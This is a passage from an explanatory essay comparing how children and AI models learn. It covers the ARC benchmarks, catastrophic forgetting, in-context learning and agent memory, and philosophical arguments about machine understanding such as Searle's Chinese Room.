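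Some psychologists hold that children could not learn their first words without inborn assumptions, such as that a new word names a whole object and not its colour or its handle. The experiment weakens that argument for common nouns, since the model had no such assumption built in. But the experiment's limits make it hard to conclude much more. The model read transcripts, so it never had to find words in a stream of sound. The test covered only a few nouns and always included the right answer among four choices. The camera followed Sam's head, and parents tend to name what a child is already looking at, so the recordings already tended to show objects as they were named. A two-year-old also uses "ball" to ask for a ball, or to complain that it has rolled under the sofa, which is much more than matching the word to a picture.

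### New combinations of known parts

A child who knows what "twice" means and learns a new verb, such as "to dax", can dax twice without further instruction. Psychologists call this systematic generalisation, the ability to recombine known parts in new ways. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability unless they are built to imitate a system of symbols and rules.

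Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in 2018 with a small artificial language of commands. A network had to turn "walk twice" into the actions WALK WALK, and to handle longer commands with "left", "around" and "after" in the same way. When they picked the training commands at random, the network got over 99 per cent of the remaining ones right. In another test, the training commands included "jump" only by itself, but used the other verbs in every kind of combination. The network then had to carry out "jump twice" and similar commands. It got about 1 per cent right, so its earlier score had not shown that it could combine words in ways missing from its training.

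In 2023, Lake and Baroni published a different result in *Nature*. They gave 25 people a few examples of an invented language, in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating a circle three times. People interpreted new combinations correctly about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a network on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented grammar, so that memorising any one grammar was useless. The network lowered its loss by getting better at working out a new grammar from the examples in the input. After training, it did about as well as the people and made similar mistakes. But it failed almost completely on commands longer than those in its training, and on new types of sentence structure.

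This refutes the claim that ordinary networks cannot generalise systematically at all. Lake and Baroni did have to arrange the practice, but children also get a lot of practice in combining words. The original test has since become easy for large language models. In 2022, Google researchers showed that a model could solve at least 99 per cent of it, including long commands, when given 14 examples and prompted to break each command into parts. But the commands had been public for years, so tests that keep their tasks secret give better evidence about current models.

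### Learning a new game

The best-known tests of that kind come from François Chollet, a software engineer who objected that AI researchers were measuring skill when they should measure how efficiently a system gains skill. A developer can buy a high score on nearly any fixed task with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet therefore proposed a measure that, leaving out the weights and averages, looks like this for a single task:

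intelligence ~ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system has before it starts the task, and generalisation difficulty is how much the test differs from what the system has already encountered. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that started with fewer priors and practised less is more intelligent.

Chollet's ARC tests use puzzles that require little background knowledge. In the first two versions, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. At its launch, every frontier model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder.

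That changed within six months. The table combines figures from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, with figures for the standard set-up from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best set-up | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
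| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the standard set-up understated what its models could do. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra in September confirmed this, and the foundation now reports both scores. A model's parameters do not change while it plays in either set-up. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes how a much smaller system scored 75.56 per cent in this way. It tried a few actions at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out, which it consulted later.

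The foundation describes the games as 100 per cent solvable by humans, which means only that at least two people beat each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by members of the public at the 25 published games, of which 145 (about 42 per cent) succeeded. On the first ARC test, crowd workers in an independent study averaged 64 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. A score of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore well above average human performance, because the model must complete every level about as efficiently as the median person who finished that level, or more so.

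The number of actions a player takes measures how much experience of the game the player needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models could finish the games. So within a single new game, the best models now learn from less experience than people typically do.

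Whether they are more efficient in Chollet's full sense depends on what counts as priors. If the trillions of words in a model's training text count, the denominator becomes enormous. But the people in the study also brought decades of experience to the games, much of it perhaps with other video games, and there is no agreed way to measure both on one scale. Some of the skill evidently does not need a huge body of text, because Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, solved 35.69 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 on the public leaderboard.

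### Imitation and discovery

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that large language models are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, which passes on what people have already found out. Children imitate too, but they also discover things by experimenting, and Gopnik holds that predicting text does not teach a system to do that.

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik reported two kinds of experiment in 2023, both with models that are now several generations old. In one, children aged three to seven, adults and language models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a teapot, which has a round base; and a stove, which is of no use. Children chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time, and adults about 95 per cent. The best model, GPT-4, chose it about three quarters of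 the time, and the weakest less than a tenth. The models did much better when asked simply which objects go together.

The other kind used a machine that lights up when certain blocks are placed on it. Some machines need only one block of the right type, while others need two together. Four-year-olds who could play with the machine soon worked out which rule applied. The language models of the time had trouble drawing the same conclusion, even when given a written record of what the children had tried and seen.

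Those scores no longer describe the best models. ARC-AGI-3 largely tests whether a system can find hidden rules by experiment, and models have since also proved mathematical results that no text contained. Gopnik's contrast always fit pretraining better than reinforcement learning, which can reward results that nobody has written down.

The contrast between training and human learning still partly holds. People gave the model the game and defined winning, while a toddler emptying a kitchen cupboard has no score to raise. ARC Prize says that its games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that solving them amounts to human-level general intelligence.

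### Statistics in the cradle

So far the comparison has mostly turned up differences, but infants also do something that looks very much like the simplest kind of language model. Speech has few pauses between words, so a baby has to find out where one word stops and the next begins. In 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech made of four invented words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order and without breaks. The only clue was how well each syllable predicted the next:

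P(next syllable is Y, given X) = (number of times XY occurs) ÷ (number of times X occurs)

Inside a word this probability was 1, since "da" always followed "bi". At the end of a word it was about one third, because any of the other three words could come next. Afterwards, the infants listened longer to sequences that crossed a boundary between words than to the words themselves. Infants tend to listen longer to what is new, so these infants had evidently learned the difference after hearing each word only 45 times.

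A program that predicts the next syllable from the last would estimate these same probabilities. The finding therefore makes it hard to dismiss training as "mere statistics" and unlike anything children do. But it does not show that children learn the rest of language this way. In later experiments, infants failed to pick out invented words when those words varied in length, as real ones do.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

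People who think training resembles human learning often say that comparisons of word counts start too late, because the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a newborn's brain were its pretraining. Frank lists this among the possible explanations of the data gap. Some researchers think that infants are born with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, and others that the brain's layout steers them towards such knowledge quickly.

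The reply is convincing for abilities that people share with other animals, such as seeing in depth or expecting solid things to stay solid. It explains less about language, because our ancestors' genes contained no English, and a baby will learn whichever language the people around it speak. The genome is also far too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, or about 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". Evolution must therefore pass on mostly rules for growing and wiring a brain. Those rules resemble a network design and training procedure chosen by engineers more than a set of pretrained parameters.

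### Could a brain use backpropagation?

Both brains and neural networks learn by changing the strength of many connections, and the hard part is working out which ones to change. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much each parameter contributed. Francis Crick argued in 1989 that real nerve cells were unlikely to do this. The backward calculation has to use the same connection strengths as the forward one, but signals between nerve cells mostly travel one way, and no known mechanism would keep a separate set of return connections exactly matched. Backpropagation also needs separate forward and backward phases, and it is not clear that brains alternate between the two.

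Some of these obstacles are smaller than they looked. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent the error back through fixed random connections, and the network still learned because its forward connections gradually aligned with the random ones. But two years later, a group that included Lillicrap found that this method and similar ones did far worse than backpropagation on a large, realistic set of photographs. In other proposals, the brain represents errors as differences in the activity of cells, and feedback nudges that activity towards a better answer before the connections change. Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued in 2020 that the brain may approximate backpropagation in this way, though nobody has shown that it does.

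The evidence for a resemblance to reinforcement learning is better. In experiments on monkeys in the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine-releasing cells fired when the animal got an unexpected sip of juice. Once a light reliably came before the juice, the cells fired at the light instead, and their activity dipped if the juice then failed to come. They seemed to signal the difference between the reward the monkey expected and the one it got. Samuel's checkers program adjusted its weights using a similar difference, between an earlier score and a later one.

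Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, suggested in 2023 that it may be a better learning procedure than whatever the brain uses. He reasoned that language models hold far more factual knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections. But a brain has the opposite problem, because it must set an enormous number of connections from only a few hundred million words, so a procedure that suits a language model may not suit a brain.

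## Can a model keep learning once it is in use?

Someone who burns the rice will probably use more water next time. A chatbot can take a user's correction into account for the rest of a conversation, but it may well repeat the mistake in the next one, because developers normally stop changing a model's parameters when they release it.

Developers have good reasons for keeping the parameters fixed. The same parameters usually serve very many people, so whatever one user taught the model would affect everyone else. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that malicious users could make such a model racist, and even well-meaning ones could gradually erase its original training. It also reports a warning by the computer scientist Yejin Choi that the results of safety tests done before a model's release may no longer hold if the model keeps changing. Privacy is another reason. When Anthropic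 released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to detect misuse, but said it would not train new models on that data.

### Outsourced learning

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once they are in use. Engineers collect and filter the data, choose the loss or the reward, order the training stages and check the results. If the world changes, they have to do much of this again. A child does most of this work herself. Given a new toy, a toddler may try things at random, watch another child, follow an adult's instructions or imagine what the toy could do, and nobody plans when she switches between these. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that the field has outsourced learning to human experts, and they think this makes AI systems unreliable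 because real life always includes cases that the training data did not cover.

Their proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observation, as babies do when they get better at distinguishing the sounds of the language around them. Pretraining on text is this kind of learning. Learning by observation works well with huge amounts of data and can find abstract patterns in them, but it has no mechanism for selecting which data to get next and is poor at distinguishing causes from coincidences.

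System B learns by action, as babies do when they learn to walk. They roll, crawl and wobble until something works, rather than starting by copying how adults walk. Reinforcement learning, which falls in this category, can find solutions nobody has demonstrated, but it often needs an enormous number of attempts and a clearly defined reward.

The two systems could help each other. System A could predict what an action would do, so System B would not have to try everything. System B could push an object to see what happens, which would give System A better evidence about causes than watching alone.

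System M, the controller, would decide when to use each. It would use signals such as uncertainty and prediction errors to choose what to pay attention to, when to explore and which memories to replay. Dupoux and colleagues compare this to sleep, when the brain shuts out most sights and sounds, blocks movement and replays earlier experience. System M would take over work that engineers now do by hand. Nobody has built the full design, which its inventors call a blueprint.

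Their description of how companies build models is accurate, but the contrast with children is less sharp than it seems. Parents and teachers also choose much of what children learn. In the proposed design, System M's rules are fixed too. Evolution would have set them in an animal, and an outer round of optimisation would have to set them in a machine, so some of the learning would still happen elsewhere. The experts need not be human. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents form hypotheses about how to build a model, edit and run the code, and select the best result. Another program then does the engineers' job, but the released model still does not learn from its own use.

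### Why new training overwrites old skills

An obvious remedy would be to keep training the model while people use it. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys abilities the model already had.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small neural network that learned to add. They first trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, such as 1 + 6, until it got them all right. Then they trained it only on the sums that contain a 2. After a single round, it could no longer answer the earlier sums properly. In another experiment, they copied a classic memory test in which people learn a list of word pairs, then a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners. People still remembered about half of the first list, but the network lost almost all of it.

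Training a model on new material can make it worse at old material, even when the two are compatible. For example, suppose a model's output is ax₁ + bx₂, with a and b both starting at 0. In the first example, inputs of 1 and 1 should give 2, and training on it raises both parameters equally until each is 1. The model is then trained only on a second example, in which inputs of 1 and 0 should give 0. The error now depends only on a, so a falls to 0 and b stays at 1. The model gets the second example right, but its output for the first has dropped from 2 to 1. With a = 0 and b = 2, it would have got both right, and training on the two examples together would have found those values.

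Developers therefore often mix old data into new training, which is called replay. But people who adapt someone else's model usually don't have the old data. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) looked for the source of forgetting in this situation by freezing different parts of language models during further training. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the forgetting was concentrated in the parameters that produce the output scores for tokens that rarely occurred in the new text.

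The remedy changes a setting in Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its slopes have been, so even parameters with tiny slopes can move a long way. A small constant in the divisor limits this effect. Raising that constant for the output parameters alone removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, without making the models worse at the new material. In the eighth, training was unstable. Trying to repair the same parameters after training recovered less than 5 per cent of what was lost.

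Language models usually lose only some of their abilities when they are fine-tuned. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites an earlier finding that scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell by about 10 per cent after repeated fine-tuning. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning can change what task a model takes its input to be, leaving the old ability intact but harder to bring out. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025), successive fine-tuning improved specialist knowledge but worsened reasoning and reading comprehension. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, limited forgetting to 0.25 per cent by undoing some of the changes fine-tuning had made. These results are encouraging, but they come from prepared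 datasets, whereas a person learns from experience that is unsorted and continuous.

### Learning from the input

The best argument against "essentially nothing" is in-context learning. Suppose the input is "Femp are more dangerous than glon. Compared with femp, glon are", where "femp" and "glon" are made-up words. The program splits the text into familiar tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. In each of the model's many layers, a calculation called attention compares every position with the earlier ones and adds in information from those that match. By the last layer, the numbers at the final "are" can therefore reflect that "glon" came after "more dangerous than". The model turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token, and "less" gets a high one.

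No parameter has changed, so if the user deletes the first sentence, the model has no basis for predicting "less" rather than "more". The ability to use the sentence comes from pretraining. Real texts often introduce names and terms that matter later, so parameters that use earlier text lower the loss.

It may seem odd to call this learning, since the model is only computing its fixed function. But a fixed function can contain a learning procedure. Take the one-parameter model y = wx again. After one step of gradient descent from w = 0, its output for an input of 3 was 3. A formula without w gives the same answer, using only the step size of 0.1 and the two training examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4):

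output = 0.1 × [(1 × 3) × 2 + (2 × 3) × 4] = 3

The formula multiplies each example's input by the new input, uses the result to weight that example's target, and adds up the weighted targets. Attention works in much the same way. It compares the current position with earlier ones and adds up information from them, weighted by how well each one matches.

In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on examples in its input. They also trained small models on many problems of this type, and the trained models behaved almost exactly as gradient descent would. With more layers, a model can carry out more steps.

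This is good evidence that in-context learning can be learning in the engineers' sense, but it comes from simplified models that fitted lines to points. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues note in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) that the resemblance to gradient descent holds where gradient descent is the best method for the problem. Other studies they cite found that how a model generalises from its input depends on its size and the variety of its training data. We therefore can't assume that a chatbot runs gradient descent on a sentence about femp. The sentence also stops having an effect once it is no longer in the input.

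### Facts in the parameters and facts in the input

Facts last in a model's parameters, but in some ways they are more useful to the model in its input. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time when given the name.

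After training on sentences that put the name first, the model gave the right description half the time when given the name, but never gave the right name when given the description. Names are easier to reproduce exactly than descriptions, so the difficulty of the answer does not explain the failure. The model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues tried larger and smaller models, different wordings and extra examples of facts in both orders, but none of these changes helped.

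They also found a gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given those parents' names, it could name the child only 33 per cent of the time. This evidence is weaker, since nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4's training text contained, and its developers may have discouraged it from answering questions about private individuals. People have trouble with order too, such as when reciting the alphabet backwards, but a person who has learned who composed a piece can normally say what that composer wrote.

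Language models have no such difficulty when the fact is in their input. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either as fine-tuning data or as text in the input. On the celebrity facts from the reversal study, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly from the input, but was almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The input had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the facts used made-up words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". The fine-tuned model did better than chance when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, perhaps because it could use other facts to work out the answer. Some questions about a category that the data barely mentioned remained hard either way.

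The researchers then had a model read the data in its input and write out what followed from it, including the reversed statements. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences worked much better than fine-tuning on the original data alone, and in many cases better than giving a model the original data in its input.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, changed the training task instead. Ordinary fine-tuning still left Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, near zero on reversed facts. When the model was trained to fill in words that the researchers had hidden, its score on the celebrity facts rose to 45 per cent. The score was zero when they never hid the item that the reversed question would ask for. Comparisons of the model's internal numbers suggest that it had stored "A is B" and "B is A" as two separate facts, not as a single piece of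 knowledge that it could use in both directions.

### Memory outside the parameters

Many products now save information between conversations. According to Transformer, when Claude seems to remember a user, the program is looking up notes from earlier chats in a separate database. Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, can also write files and read them later.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such memory makes agents better with experience. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so remembering which units the prices are in should raise its score. Halfway through,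 the researchers rename tables and change formats, which makes some of what the agent has found out false.

A strong model could score well here without learning anything during the test. The researchers therefore compared each system with the same system starting afresh on every question:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25 per cent, because it has gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average gain, 25.4 per cent, with the full history of the task in its input. With a notepad that it had to update, the same model gained 18.2 per cent. A more elaborate system called ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6 per cent with GPT-5.4 and cost the most to run.

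Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. This is doubtful for GPT-5.4, which gained 20.1 per cent with the full history and 20.2 per cent with Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves selected memories. They also saw agents stick to mistaken early conclusions after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

These models date from early 2026 or before, and the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed no newer ones in late November. Later models seem to make better use of notes. Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire and found that memory files improved Fable 5's performance about three times as much as the earlier Opus 4.8's.

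### Changing the parameters during use

Other researchers want experience to change the parameters themselves. Google's Titans design, which Transformer describes, adds a small memory module to a fixed main model. The module updates its own parameters when the input contains something surprising. A later Google model, HOPE, changes some parameters quickly and others slowly, so that new information is less likely to overwrite old knowledge. It beat standard models on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. Google did not test whether HOPE could pick up new skills in real-world settings.

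Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, propose a slower method that extracts general lessons from users' sessions and then trains the model on them. Many neuroscientists think the brain learns in a similar way, with the hippocampus quickly storing single episodes and the cortex gradually learning what they have in common. *Latent learning* (2025) argues that storing episodes also lets brains and language models use experience more flexibly, because they can return to an episode to answer a question that did not matter at the time.

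Some products other than chatbots already adapt in use. Social media feeds adjust to what people click on. According to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026), MVTec Software introduced a continual-learning feature in June 2026 that lets its industrial image-recognition software adapt to changes in production.

### The notebook problem

To count as learning from experience, a change should result from the system's own history, last beyond the interaction and help with new cases. A module that updates itself during use would qualify if it worked well. In-context learning helps with new cases but does not last. A database entry recording the name of a user's dog lasts but helps with hardly anything else. If a company trains its next model on users' conversations, the effects last and apply to new cases, but engineers choose the conversations and the training method, so the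 complaint about outsourcing still applies.

An agent that keeps notes is hard to classify. If it writes down "electronics prices are in cents" and needs fewer queries the next day, experience has lastingly improved its performance without changing its parameters. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses a definition of continual learning that includes such memories as well as changes to parameters. *Continual Learning in Token Space* relays an argument for including them from Letta, a company that makes software for agents. Letta argues that an agent's behaviour depends on its text as well as its parameters, so changing the text is another way of learning. Transformer, by contrast, treats learning as updating parameters, and compares the fixed model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

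In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar case, in which Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. If they are right, an agent that always consults its files can learn by writing in them.

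The model may have learned something even though another copy, given its files, would do just as well without ever having opened the database. Engineers can copy trained parameters too, so if copying showed that no learning had taken place, training wouldn't count as learning either.

A better objection is that notes capture only part of what people gain from experience. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. Over several days he still got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, but each day he did not remember having done it before. An agent with a notebook is in nearly the opposite position. It can have a perfect record of every session, but practice does not make the model better at reading or reasoning. Its notes can include instructions or even working programs, which carry over some skills, but it has to find and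 read them each time.

It therefore seems most accurate to say that the agent, but not the model, has learned about the database. A company can truthfully advertise "an assistant that learns from you" even if the model inside it has not changed since its release.

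## Can a computer program mean anything by its symbols?

When an agent saves the note "electronics prices are in cents", it stores a string of characters. People who read the note take it to be about prices. The philosophical question is whether the note, or anything inside the agent, would be about prices without those readers. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A belief about the weather has this property, for example. The term has little to do with intending to do something.

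The German philosopher Franz Brentano revived the medieval term in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He held that every mental act has an object, as anyone who hopes must hope for something, and that nothing physical has this feature. The object need not exist. A child can look for a unicorn but cannot touch one, so being about a thing is different from ordinary relations such as touching it.

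Some physical things seem to be about something. A map of Paris is about Paris, and a red traffic light means "stop". The usual explanation is that they get their meaning from the people who make and use them, which philosophers call derived intentionality. If everyone forgot how to read maps, the map would be just coloured paper. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has by itself, such as a thirsty woman's thought about water, which needs no reader. People can read meaning into a chatbot's output, but the dispute is over whether the machine has any meaning of its own.

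### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that a computer program means nothing by its symbols comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a badly burnt one and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, the program could answer no, although that fact is not in the story, because the programmers had given it information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

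Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits alone in a room, knowing no Chinese, with a stock of Chinese characters and an English rulebook. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes other shapes out, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The man in the room carries out every step of the program.
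2. He does not understand any Chinese.
3. So carrying out the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that the man lacks.
5. So the computer does not understand Chinese either, at least not because of its program.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines. But he argued that a program alone is not enough for thought, because it handles symbols only by their shape. The symbols in a computer have "only a syntax but no semantics", he wrote, and any meaning they seem to have is in the minds of the programmers and users.

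The argument was meant to cover every program, so it also covers large language models. The man's rulebook would then contain parameters and instructions for multiplying and adding them, and he would turn characters into numbers and back.

### Four replies to Searle

Researchers at Berkeley told Searle that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese, so the system could not understand it either. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that this last step does not follow, because a part of someone can do what the person cannot. For example, part of your brain uses the slightly different images in your two eyes to work out how far away a cup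 is, even if you could not do the geometry.

Searle was right, though, that good answers alone do not prove that the system understands. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2024) likewise argue in *Do artificial intelligence systems understand?* that a program can solve a task without understanding it. The weakness in Searle's answer is its confident judgement about a process unlike anything we have experienced. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, which would take a man doing one a second about 500 years.

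People at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would have some connection with real hamburgers. Searle noted that they were conceding that handling symbols is not enough, since they had added causal relations with the outside world. He also thought the robot would not help, because if the man sat inside it, some of his Chinese characters would come from the camera and others would move the legs, but he would not know this. Many later philosophers, however, have argued that what a symbol is about depends on how it is connected to the world, whether or not anyone inside can tell. If they are right, the man's ignorance does not settle what the robot's symbols mean.

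In another reply, the program simulates each nerve cell in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaced the nerve cells with water pipes. The man produces Chinese answers by opening and closing valves according to the rulebook, yet neither he nor the pipes understand them. Searle argued that the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity without its power to cause understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet. But a simulated calculation produces a real sum, and Searle did not establish that understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic. He also did not identify what gives nerve cells this power, so nobody can check whether pipes or computer chips lack it.

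According to the last reply, we know that other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. The room was supposed to show that the behaviour can occur without understanding. Elsewhere in the paper, he allowed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to credit it with a mind until we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. So he accepted behaviour as evidence of a mind, and some philosophers think that learning about the program does not cancel that evidence.

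### Judging by behaviour

Daniel Dennett developed a theory of belief based on prediction in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and *The Intentional Stance* (1987). People playing against a chess computer predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will pick a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Predicting the move from the physics of the computer's circuits or the design of its program would be possible, but would take far too long. In his view, a system has beliefs if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

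Searle thought that such views attribute beliefs too readily. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and Searle objected that a theory that implies minds are everywhere cannot explain what makes something a mind. Dennett accepted that the difference between thermostats and minds is one of degree. Crediting a thermostat with beliefs doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from its simple design, but doing the same with a chess computer makes its moves far easier to predict.

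A harder case for Dennett is Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table of all sensible conversations of a certain length. The stance would predict its replies as well as it predicts a clever person's, but the machine seems to have no beliefs at all. Nobody could build such a table, so the case threatens Dennett's definition more than his practical advice. With language models, the difficulty is that the stance predicts them well in some respects and badly in others. The models that Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned could recall an invented fact in the order they had learned it but not in reverse. Dennett can accommodate this by crediting them with something less than the full belief.

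Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also start from behaviour, but they treat it as evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. They take it as a plain observation that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when someone asks it for the capital of Spain and it says Madrid. They argue that understanding a question requires knowing what its words mean, that knowledge requires beliefs, and that answering is an action with a goal. They conclude that language models are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents".

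Their answer to the Chinese Room follows from this. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the possibility that he is innocent does not make the evidence worthless. Similarly, an imaginary room that answers without understanding shows only that answers can mislead us. A sceptic must identify what the room lacks, then show that understanding requires it and that language models lack it too. Calling a model "just autocomplete" does none of this. That description could be true of a model that also understands, just as a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and is also worth a hundred dollars.

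This criticism of "just" is right, but the starting observation is less secure than Cappelen and Dever suppose. People are good at recognising understanding in other people but worse at judging whether computers have it. Some confided in ELIZA, which only rearranged their words. Because people have already misjudged talking programs, we need a separate check before we rely on their judgement of the next one. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts Cappelen and Dever's complaint that traditional theories of language are modelled too closely on people, but adds that people's judgements about chatbots also rest on humanising assumptions.

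### Words explained by other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each unknown word is defined by more unknown words. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round and asked how a symbol in a computer could be connected to what it stands for, rather than to more symbols.

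Harnad proposed grounding some words in sensory perception and defining the rest in terms of them. A system that can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra it sees. He expected neural networks to do the recognising and a symbol system to combine the names.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about language models, which turn tokens into lists of numbers called vectors. They found that researchers use "grounding" for five things: connecting a representation to something in the world, to sensations and movements, to other words, to what a conversation partner means, or to a store of facts. Only the first, referential grounding, connects a representation to something other than another representation.

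This applies even to Harnad's own solution. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people ever see, hear and do, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would closely link its word for "dog" to the look and sound of dogs. But it would still have only recordings, just as a language model has only text, so what makes any of its states about dogs would remain an open question. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the only kind relevant here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

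### The octopus and the parrot

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting what one person will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying itself.

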